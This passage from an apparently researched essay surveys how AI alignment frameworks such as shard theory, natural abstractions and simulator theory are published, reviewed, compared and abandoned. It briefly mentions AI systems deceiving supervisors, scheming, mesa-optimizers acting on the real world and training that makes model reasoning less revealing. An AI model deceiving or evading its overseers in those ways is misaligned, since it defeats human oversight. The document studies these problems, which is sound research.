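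Another participant complained that the forum rewards people more for finding fault with someone else's paradigm than for proposing a useful new one. He compared the discussion to crabs in a bucket and published mainly on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. The shard theory scores don't support his complaint about rewards, since the founding essays scored higher than the critiques. They do fit his wider concern that people don't build on one another's work. A post proposing a game-theoretic model of shards scored 11, and a newcomer's 2024 experiment on "shard-like behavior" scored 6. Those posts might have been weaker, but the scores gave their authors little encouragement to continue.

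Access to forums has also caused trouble. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* reports that its author applied three times without getting a direct answer. Because of a bug, he couldn't even reply to comments on a post he had co-written. He found it easier to publish a safety paper at an AI conference and discuss it there. An administrator answered that nearly every researcher consulted before the launch had refused to join an open forum, because they expected the comments to be poor. The administrator said members were more like curators than authors, and pointed out that anyone could comment through LessWrong. The author replied that this left outsiders waiting and hoping for someone to promote their work.

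Reputation helped people join the Alignment Forum. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator said it helped to write good comments, attend certain events and be "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. Conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers to limit this kind of advantage, although a famous author's preprint will attract attention anyway.

### What would a journal have done better?

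Forums let authors argue with one another faster than a journal would have. Soares replied to Turner's diamond proposal seven days after it appeared, and Turner answered in the comments. Authors can also correct a post after people have read it. Almost 14 months after publishing his essay on reward, Turner added a note at the top limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods. The note helps later readers, but people who had already picked up the broader claim may never have seen it.

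A journal might not have accepted the founding essays. Several were long, informal and unfinished, and Wentworth defended working this way. The Alignment Journal, a new publication born of dissatisfaction with existing ones, says that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment research. It also criticises machine-learning conferences for favouring short-term improvements in capabilities and relying on rushed reviewers. Forums are fast, but the journal says that only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review. This may be why shard theory attracted many critics and infra-Bayesianism, which far fewer people can follow, attracted few.

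Peer review doesn't guarantee careful checking either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded. Reviewers might have made the frameworks' founders cite one another, but writing a paragraph on related work is much easier than making a prediction that could settle a disagreement.

### Where alignment research appears now

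Papers and forum posts still form partly separate literatures. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covered only peer-reviewed research. It called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum central platforms within certain communities, and acknowledged that a complete analysis would need to include them. Readers who rely on such reviews could miss much of the debate over the five frameworks.

There is no recent count of how much alignment research appears in each place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and treats machine-learning and language-processing conferences as where most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears. But its figures cover papers on all subjects, so they don't show what share concerns alignment.

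The two literatures do overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites Alignment Forum posts from 2020 and 2022 and a short forum note from April 2026, as well as papers. In the other direction, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, which began in December 2024, let users nominate arXiv papers and outside blog posts for the first time. The paper version of the maze study got 70 karma and no comments when someone posted it on LessWrong in October 2023, perhaps because users had already discussed the results there in March.

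### New rules for AI-written posts

Language models have made it much easier to write a long essay with its own vocabulary, so readers can no longer assume that somebody who wrote one probably put a lot of time into the idea. LessWrong at first told users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words they wrote with AI help and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced these rules inconsistently on established users.

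In 2026, LessWrong introduced a stricter policy that requires text written or substantially revised by a language model to go in a labelled block. It also extended automatic rejection, which had applied to new users, to established users whose unlabelled text scores too high on an AI detector. The moderators' main reason was that a post should express what its author believes. Otherwise, the author may not be able to explain why a claim is stated so confidently.

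Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up and then edits the result. The moderators replied that light editing was fine and that the detector had not flagged his posts. The EA Forum (2026) took a milder approach in July, when it began testing automatic labels based on a detector's score.

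### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is a more direct attempt to combine the speed of forums with proper review. It plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work. This would give readers the comparison with earlier work that forum rules leave to the author. By September 2026, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

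The journal's standards would suit some frameworks better than others. Its editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as theorems or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They also welcome refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea, which could give critics of a framework more credit than karma does. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents would fit easily. Shard theory would probably need a sharper definition of a shard, and the editors will reject essays that only set out an agenda. Kosoy, who founded one of the frameworks, is one of the journal's eight senior editors and so may help decide what counts as an adequate treatment of the others.

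## Do newsletters, reviews and surveys connect the frameworks?

The Alignment Journal plans to have a reviewer explain how each accepted paper relates to earlier work. Others have tried to give readers an overview of the whole field through newsletters and annual reviews. In these, they do up to three things: list who is working on what, restate the work in terms outsiders can follow, and compare bodies of work to show where they conflict or support each other.

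A list that included natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism would name Wentworth and Kosoy. A restatement would explain natural latents or credal sets with an example. A comparison would make a point like Kosoy's, that anyone who claims all minds learn the same concepts needs a theory of what minds can learn.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, when he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Someone at a seminar had suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another, and Shah offered to do it all himself. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he reported 889 subscribers. He would have expected only 100 to 200 if nearly every safety researcher had signed up. Each issue took him about 15 hours.

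He was good at restating other people's ideas. One issue of the Alignment Newsletter carried a summary of Wentworth's post "Alignment as Translation". According to the summary, as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, the main constraint becomes the interface through which people tell them what to do, and the difficulty is that a user's abstractions differ from the system's. A reader could learn from this why Wentworth cared about abstraction without reading any of his mathematics.

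Shah thought his opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors tend to overrate their own ideas and readers benefit from the view of a researcher who didn't do the work. These opinions offered some comparison, but mostly between each paper and his own view of alignment. He decided at the start to avoid strong critiques in the newsletter, and expressed sharper disagreements on the Alignment Forum, in private or in a version for his colleagues. He often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand.

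The newsletter later became more selective. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah wrote that his views had settled into a fairly firm framework and that he now chose articles partly because they agreed with it. He warned that other researchers would choose quite different articles. Readers who relied on the newsletter were therefore less likely to hear about work based on other assumptions.

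The Alignment Newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, and its contributors could volunteer or be paid. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) lists eight active summarisers. By 2021, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah still produced most of the content. After a long break, he told readers that he had been busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. The newest issue listed on his *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is number 173, from July 2022.

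### Reviews for donors and newcomers

From 2016 to 2021, a writer called Larks published a yearly review to help donors choose between AI safety organisations. Larks judged what each organisation had produced and compared it with the budget, much as a securities analyst would. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for also developing theses about how the field was changing, and called this far harder than summarising a year's research.

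Larks sorted papers mainly by organisation, so readers had to find links between theories themselves. The 2021 review used 21 tags, such as "Interpretability" and "AgentFoundations", but none for any of the five frameworks. Larks pointed out some links in passing. One paper described an AI that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when it is unsure what the teacher would do. A forum post about the paper explained that it dealt with mesa-optimizers, but the paper never used the word, perhaps because of its reviewers, so someone searching the academic literature for "mesa" would have missed it.

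Larks wrote the reviews while holding a job and apologised for cutting corners. In the 2021 review, Larks also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation it covered. By 2023, Gavin was calling them "the late Larks reviews".

Thomas and Eli (2022) wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* for people who wanted to understand the field. Thomas did most of the writing while training under Wentworth. They spent about 75 hours on 24 organisations and approaches, roughly three hours each, and gave an opinion on most of them.

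Several of these opinions apply one framework to another researcher's plan. Stuart Armstrong wanted an AI to keep every interpretation of its reward data and then choose a safe one. Citing Turner's argument about reward, Thomas objected that even a correct statement of human goals doesn't show how to get a neural network to adopt them. Hubinger was considering "myopic" systems, which optimize only for the present step and so gain nothing from deceiving people for a later benefit. Thomas thought simulator theory was a better way to approach this.

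He also listed ways simulator theory could fail to produce a safe system. A language model might write a story with a mesa-optimizer as a character, and that character might realise where it was and try to affect the real world. Or the model itself might have a goal other than prediction. In 2026, Marks and colleagues examined much the same disagreement about where a chatbot's goals lie.

These are real comparisons, but most are only a sentence or two long, and Thomas and Eli warned that many of their opinions could easily change. In one case, the conclusion depended on the definition of an optimizer. Langosco and colleagues had said their maze experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimization, but Thomas called the results misaligned mesa-optimization because he would count almost any reinforcement learning agent as an optimizer.

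Thomas and Eli also charted where organisations stood on two questions, how hard alignment is and how promising it is to have AI do the research. This helps explain why people choose different plans, but it doesn't show what their theories predict. Several researchers used the comments to correct their entries. The last update was in October 2022, and Thomas and Eli invited others to write later versions.

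### The shallow reviews

Gavin and a co-author published an index of active research in November 2023. Their main condition for including work was that they had heard of it and at least one person was doing it. They guessed that the index contained more than ten inaccurate claims. A larger team followed with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and Arb Research published the third review in the series in 2025.

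| Review | Time per entry | Links | How it classified agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | About 200 | By subfield, with a space for Yudkowsky's criteria for trustworthy projects, which the reviewers left unscored |
| 2024 | About 1 hour | About 300 | By subfield, standard problems, assumed difficulty of alignment and type of research |
| 2025 | About 2 hours | About 800 | As in 2024, with a new division between studying models from outside and from inside |

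For 2025, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post filed under AI. A language model helped filter and sort more than 3,000 links, but it missed things, so people went through the results by hand. The team divided about 70 agendas among its members. Ten friends reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked another 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team thanked Kosoy, Wentworth and Turner, among others, for their help.

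Most entries include a "theory of change", the steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer, which puts very different projects into a common form. But the reviewers classify agendas, so a framework gets an entry only if people are pursuing a research plan based on it. Among the active agendas of 2025, the only frameworks with entries are natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism, the latter as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda.

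The most useful comparison is in the entry on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model's behaviour that most large AI companies rely on. In 2023, Gavin hadn't seen any company explain why this should be enough, so he listed what would have to be true. Three assumptions in the 2025 list bear on the frameworks: that there are no mesa-optimizers, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that there are no simulated agents. Evidence about mesa-optimization, natural abstractions or simulator theory would therefore be evidence about the industry's main method. The companies might not accept these assumptions as their own, but the assumptions are specific enough to dispute.

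### Two entries side by side

The 2024 reviewers put natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda in different parts of their section on theory. In 2025, Arb Research put them next to each other under "ontology identification", the problem of working out how an AI's basic concepts correspond to ours.

| | Natural abstractions | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Explain how systems learn concepts and when one set of concepts translates into another | Define alignment between two agents, and translate between an AI's ontology and ours |
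| Standard problems | Agents with different goals may seek the same means, such as resources; a superintelligence can fool its supervisors; people can't be full parties to a "value handshake" | Human values are hard to specify; goals misgeneralize; people can't be full parties to a "value handshake" |

The standard problems come from a list of 13 by the researcher davidad. In a value handshake, agents with different goals agree on a compromise. The worry is that people may understand too little of a superintelligence's thinking to negotiate with it as equals.

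The only problem the two entries share is the value handshake. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists unusually few agendas that might help with it, just these two and an effort to build AI systems whose outputs come with formal safety guarantees. It lists 29 that might help with misgeneralized goals. A reader looking for related work would therefore have three pairs of agendas to consider under the value handshake and 406 under misgeneralized goals.

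The entries on natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety both mention translating between sets of concepts, but neither explains whether one agenda could help the other. On the review's website, the natural abstractions entry lists six related topics under "see also", and Kosoy's agenda isn't one of them. Kosoy had already suggested a specific way to link the two theories.

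The problem labels can also hide connections. In 2024, the reviewers listed the successors of shard theory under only one problem, the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction. Shard theory is about how training shapes values, so it has at least as much to do with misgeneralized goals. Someone who looked under misgeneralized goals for an alternative to mesa-optimization wouldn't have found this work.

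The list also isn't neutral. The reviewers call the problems "orthodox" because each is a core challenge according to one view of the field, and they noted in 2024 that iterative alignment implicitly questions that view. A shared list is still useful. A reader of the 2024 review asked for a short table with the standard problems along one side, and the later website at least lets people see how many agendas address each problem.

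### Restating one theory at a time

People who concentrate on a single framework can examine it in more depth than a reviewer with two hours. LawrenceC restated and criticized shard theory in nine theses, published in December 2022. Leon Lang, who later worked with him on the critique of natural abstractions, wrote a separate account that broke shard theory into "atomic claims". Lang had noticed people asking whether they agreed with shard theory, and came to think this was the wrong question because someone could accept some of its claims and reject others.

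Lang didn't read the nine theses until he had finished his own account, so that it would be more independent. He then listed points that LawrenceC had emphasised and he hadn't. This is a good way to identify an informal theory's claims, since a claim that two careful readers both find is less likely to be one reader's invention.

Lang wrote in the comments that if researchers could retarget a network's search, they would no longer have an inner alignment problem. They would still have to choose which natural abstraction to use as the target, which is an outer alignment problem. He connected natural abstractions with mesa-optimization in a few lines, while discussing shard theory. Shard theorists may doubt that such a search exists.

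Interviews can also connect frameworks, because a guest can correct a misunderstanding immediately. AXRP's episode with Pope contrasted shard theory with the idea of a single coherent optimizer, and its episode with Kulveit touched on simulator theory. But an interview usually has one guest, so the founder of the rival framework isn't there to object.

### Why are comparisons scarce?

Comparing agendas takes more work than listing them. Listing 70 agendas at two hours each takes 140 hours. They form 2,415 pairs, so comparing every pair at two hours each would take 4,830 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. But most pairs don't need a comparison, and the five frameworks form only ten pairs. Even if each of those took a full 40-hour week, the total would be 400 hours. Shah spent 300 to 400 hours on the newsletter in its first year, beyond the reading and summarising he would have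 done anyway. One determined person who understood all five frameworks could therefore compare them.

Expertise seems to be the greater obstacle. Shah read far more than a typical researcher and still struggled with agent foundations. Arb Research's team say they specialize in almost none of the areas they cover. Someone can list a theory after reading a summary, but to judge whether it conflicts with another, they need to know which claims are essential and which the founders would give up, and learning that can take years. Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who for a decade had seen research partnerships drift apart as people developed different tastes. Then, after he had been giving the same talk for a year, a conversation about it with Scott Garrabrant finally affected his own research. Soon he felt that his circle of colleagues had reached "a shared space".

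The newsletter made Shah better known than any of his other work, and Arb Research had a grant for its 2025 review, so people do value overviews. But apart from one colleague, readers commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. None of this gives a reviewer much reason to spend a week on a single comparison. Arb Research searched forum links and citations for critiques of each agenda and found technical ones "somewhat rare".

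Language models could reduce the labour. Arb Research tried to have AI group the papers and revise the classification in 2025, but the results weren't very good. Models have improved much since then, and a model could now go through all 2,415 pairs and suggest the few worth an expert's attention. The expert would still have to tell a real connection from a shared word. For example, "ontology" appears in descriptions of both Wentworth's work and Kosoy's, but that alone doesn't show that a theorem about natural latents would help prove anything about infra-Bayesian agents.

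## How do frameworks fade without being refuted?

A framework fades when fewer people work on it, write about it and cite it, even though no one has shown its claims to be false. A refutation leaves something later readers can check, such as a failed prediction or an error in a proof. Activity can also fall because researchers have answered the original question or carried the useful ideas into projects with other names. These causes look much the same from outside, so a newcomer who finds dozens of posts about a theory in 2022 and hardly any last year can't tell whether someone found a fatal flaw or people just moved on.

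### How far has discussion fallen?

As a rough measure for two of the frameworks, the table shows how many posts from each year were listed on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* and *Natural Abstraction* tag pages in early 2026.

| Year | Shard theory | Natural abstractions | Natural abstractions, without one user's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| 2023 | 20 | 32 | 24 |
| 2024 | 6 | 17 | 12 |
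| 2025 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The last column leaves out 13 posts by one user, which make up a quarter of the 2023 figure. Nearly all of them are links to outside research.

The discussion died down more suddenly than the yearly totals show. Of the 54 posts on shard theory, 43 appeared between July 2022 and mid-June 2023, and only one more appeared in 2023. Natural abstractions had 23 posts from December 2022 to March 2023 but only 12 in the rest of 2023, again excluding the one user's links. Thane Ruthenis wrote five of the eight posts from 2025.

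Tags are a poor guide to research, though. The natural abstractions page lists neither Wentworth's own update for 2025 nor Demski's explanation of condensation. Tags also miss work that grew out of a framework but no longer uses its name. Both pages include posts by critics, so fewer people were developing either theory than the totals suggest. And people write many explanations and objections when a theory is new that they don't need to repeat later, so some decline was likely even if readers remained convinced.

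### What survived of shard theory

The burst of posts on shard theory ended a month after Turner and his colleagues showed they could steer the language model GPT-2-XL. Since then his group, which recruits through MATS and still calls itself Team Shard, has mostly published methods. Turner lists steering vectors, gradient routing, a way to make models forget things more thoroughly, and a paper on how training a model's outputs can make its written reasoning less revealing.

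In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. Gradient routing restricts this. In a simplified form, the update for an example x is

θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where m(x) has a 1 for each parameter that the example may change and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose trainers let texts about dangerous viruses change only one block of the network. If they later delete that block, the network should lose most of what it learned from those texts and little else. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, the technique can work even when the trainers' labels are imperfect.

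Gradient routing fits Turner's view that training builds up particular computations, because it lets trainers choose where those computations form. But gradient routing, like steering, would work just as well if shard theory were false. MATS credits shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors. Turner has said he wouldn't have tried one of his early experiments without the theory, though he hadn't yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. This is good evidence that the theory gave him ideas, but it does very little to show that the theory is true.

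Turner hasn't given up shard theory. He writes on his website that his team's experiments strongly support the idea that networks learn a blend of situational goals. The maze results don't justify that much confidence. His group still invites applicants to help formalise the theory.

The people who worked on shard theory have dispersed. Alex Cloud, who joined Team Shard as a trainee and became Turner's co-mentor, now works at Anthropic. Other former members went to Anthropic, Redwood Research and MIRI. Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University when AXRP interviewed him in June 2023, and the following year he and Belrose turned their attention to the counting argument for scheming.

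Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 for reasons unrelated to his research. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes spending months trying to stop the company from selling AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal and resigned after Google signed the deal anyway. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from July, three years after posts on shard theory had stopped.

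### A smaller audience for natural abstractions

Wentworth kept working on natural abstractions, but discussion of them also declined. Erik Jenner, looking back at the critique he had written with Chan and Lang, thought people now discussed the topic much less. This was his main reason for doubting that the critique had been useful, since there were fewer overoptimistic newcomers for it to correct. He suggested that many people might have become more pessimistic "without public fanfare", but said he could be wrong about the decline. The tag counts also show a decline, but they don't show whether pessimism caused it.

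Jenner also regretted aiming for completeness. He and Wentworth hardly seemed to disagree when they discussed the critique in the comments. But Jenner still found Wentworth's writing far more optimistic than his own view, and he thought the critique had failed to get this across.

In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his annual updates, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says his main focus is now finding the next one. The existing theory specifies which information a summary of a system has to include, but gives little guidance on what form the summary should take or what laws relate its parts. For a gas in a box, it might pick out the energy, the volume and the number of particles, but not the law for calculating the pressure from them. Wentworth also wants to learn how trained networks store the patterns in their data, a question he considers wide open.

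One reader's reply to the update is a rare public example of the lost confidence that Jenner suspected. The reader had stopped following the research in detail in summer 2024. They thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples, and that natural latents lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree". They doubted that love or humour would be natural concepts for an AI with a different kind of mind. They also saw less progress than Wentworth's forecasts implied. The reader judged that the theorems wouldn't achieve what Wentworth wants, but none of these objections refutes them.

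A few people have joined the work, including those studying condensation. Adragna, a newcomer on a fellowship at Dovetail, asks which of the many natural latents in a dataset an AI would learn. All the dogs in a collection share some information, but so do the dogs in any smaller group. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each might have a natural latent of its own. Natural abstractions has lost much of its audience but kept a small group of researchers, roughly the position infra-Bayesianism has always been in.

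### Simulator theory after chatbots

Janus was working at Conjecture when "Simulators" came out in September 2022, according to the wiki page *Janus*. Its theory had practical uses at the time. GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers better if the prompt looked like a programming tutorial for Python's sorting function, because a correctly sorted list was then the most likely continuation. After developers trained models to follow instructions, a user could simply ask the model to sort the list.

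*Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, whose author lived in janus's group house in summer 2023, says that this training "foiled" some of janus's old frameworks. Janus had to start again and has since worked mostly on the personalities and welfare of chat models.

The claims about base models may still be true, but most people no longer use base models. Other researchers have also adopted part of the theory, as Marks and colleagues did in their account of the Assistant. People may therefore be using the distinction between a model and its characters more than before, even though its best-known advocate now works on other questions.

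### MIRI turns to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course more openly, and not for the first time. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Around 2003 it turned to alignment, after he concluded that greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee greater morality. It concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017.

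MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers took part in a poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median forecast was nine years.

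One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical arguments more urgently than the public needed philosophical ones. MIRI continued some alignment research, but "much less than before", as a member of its communications team wrote on the EA Forum. The change probably reduced debate about the frameworks as well, since Soares had been one of their most active critics.

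### Who still works on the original problem?

The turnover goes well beyond these cases. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the active research agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. Concepts can outlast agendas, though. For example, people still argue about inner alignment in the terms that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019.

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody works directly on making superintelligent AI share human values or follow human instructions. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community did. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues an idea of Christiano's, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They classed most other safety research, including capability tests, control and policy, as indirect.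 They didn't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later changed the post's original title because they considered it unnecessarily provocative.

One commenter, who thought highly of ARC, estimated that a few hundred people worked directly on alignment, including those researching honesty, interpretability and how to supervise capable models. The commenter agreed that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability, but saw no reason to stop calling the incremental work alignment. Another commenter pointed out that the original list included Google DeepMind's research on debate, which isn't meant to work at every level of capability either. The list had left out CORAL, the main group behind infra-Bayesianism, and someone from CORAL wrote that they worked on alignment too.

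The gap between "almost nobody" and "a few hundred" therefore comes mostly from the definition. The post isn't evidence of a recent decline either, since *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made a similar complaint earlier. A more useful comment described a "silent shift" from alignment to "meta-alignment", meaning research that should make alignment easier to solve later. If that is right, many researchers have changed their goal without anyone showing that the earlier one was unachievable.

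### Why did people move on?

The timing suggests that language models contributed to the decline of these frameworks. Posts on natural abstractions dropped off after March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and posts on shard theory after June. MIRI gave GPT-4 as one of its reasons for changing course, and chatbots changed what janus was studying. Natural abstractions and shard theory have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to have lost their readers within a few months of each other by coincidence. However, the two most thorough critiques of natural abstractions also appeared in March 2023, so the dates can't separate their effect on that framework from GPT-4's.

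A commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post explained how language models might have had this effect. Five years earlier, people had assumed human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and hoped those insights would also show how to steer it. Companies instead reached that level through data, computation, and trial and error, which left no obvious place for an abstract theory. Another commenter replied that ARC's theory is meant to apply to language models, and that many theorists had long believed such models could reach human level. The first commenter's explanation works better for natural abstractions than for simulator theory, which was about language models from the start.

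People disagree about whether theory has to come first. Commenters noted that people canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Others cited general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from principles and physicists have spent the past century testing. In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that trial and error works well mainly where theory has already narrowed the search. Canning is a counterexample, but people could keep experimenting after a bad batch. One commenter said that understanding gives people a chance of succeeding on the first attempt, which matters more if the first failure could be fatal.

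Founders' departures explain much less. Turner kept recruiting people under the name of shard theory, and Wentworth is still working on natural abstractions.

A shortage of money does not explain MIRI's decision either, since MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024. CORAL has continued without the extra money it asked for. Funding may still have kept newcomers out, especially once funders began asking for proposals on existing directions, but a framework's records do not include people who never joined it.

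*A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* blames imitation, arguing that newcomers copy people who seem wealthy, confident and part of a growing group, and that such people mostly work on interpretability and on making models obedient rather than on philosophy and mathematics. This is plausible, but newcomers may also choose interpretability because it produces results, and either motive would lead to the same career.

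Private loss of confidence is the hardest explanation to test because people who drift away rarely announce it, though a few do. In February 2023, for example, Steven Byrnes published a post on why he wasn't working on natural abstractions, among other topics. Someone could ask the other people who wrote about either theory in 2022 and 2023 whether they still believe it and, if not, what changed their minds. Most of their names are on the tag pages.

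### Missing post-mortems

One critic complained that nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried in some of its research or why it hadn't worked. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers he considered failures, but the critic knew of no detailed account of what went wrong with MIRI's approaches. Without one, outsiders could only repeat the mistakes or take MIRI's judgement on trust.

In a short verdict published by MIRI in December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not say which ideas had failed.

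People have written fuller accounts of what went wrong in other kinds of work, such as Shimi's incubator and Google DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders. An incubator ends and a tool can do badly on a test, so there is an obvious time to write one. A framework may never reach such a point, because Wentworth can always look for the next foothold and Turner can keep hoping to formalise shard theory. The nearest equivalents are admissions about single points, such as Turner's 2025 concession on reward-seeking and Wentworth's about his Game of Life calculations.

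A founder could write a useful post-mortem without declaring the framework dead. It would list the claims the founder still believes, the ones they have dropped and the evidence that changed their mind. *The Plan* does part of this for natural abstractions by setting out what Wentworth thinks the theory still lacks. For shard theory, a newcomer has to piece this information together from 54 tagged posts and Turner's later corrections.
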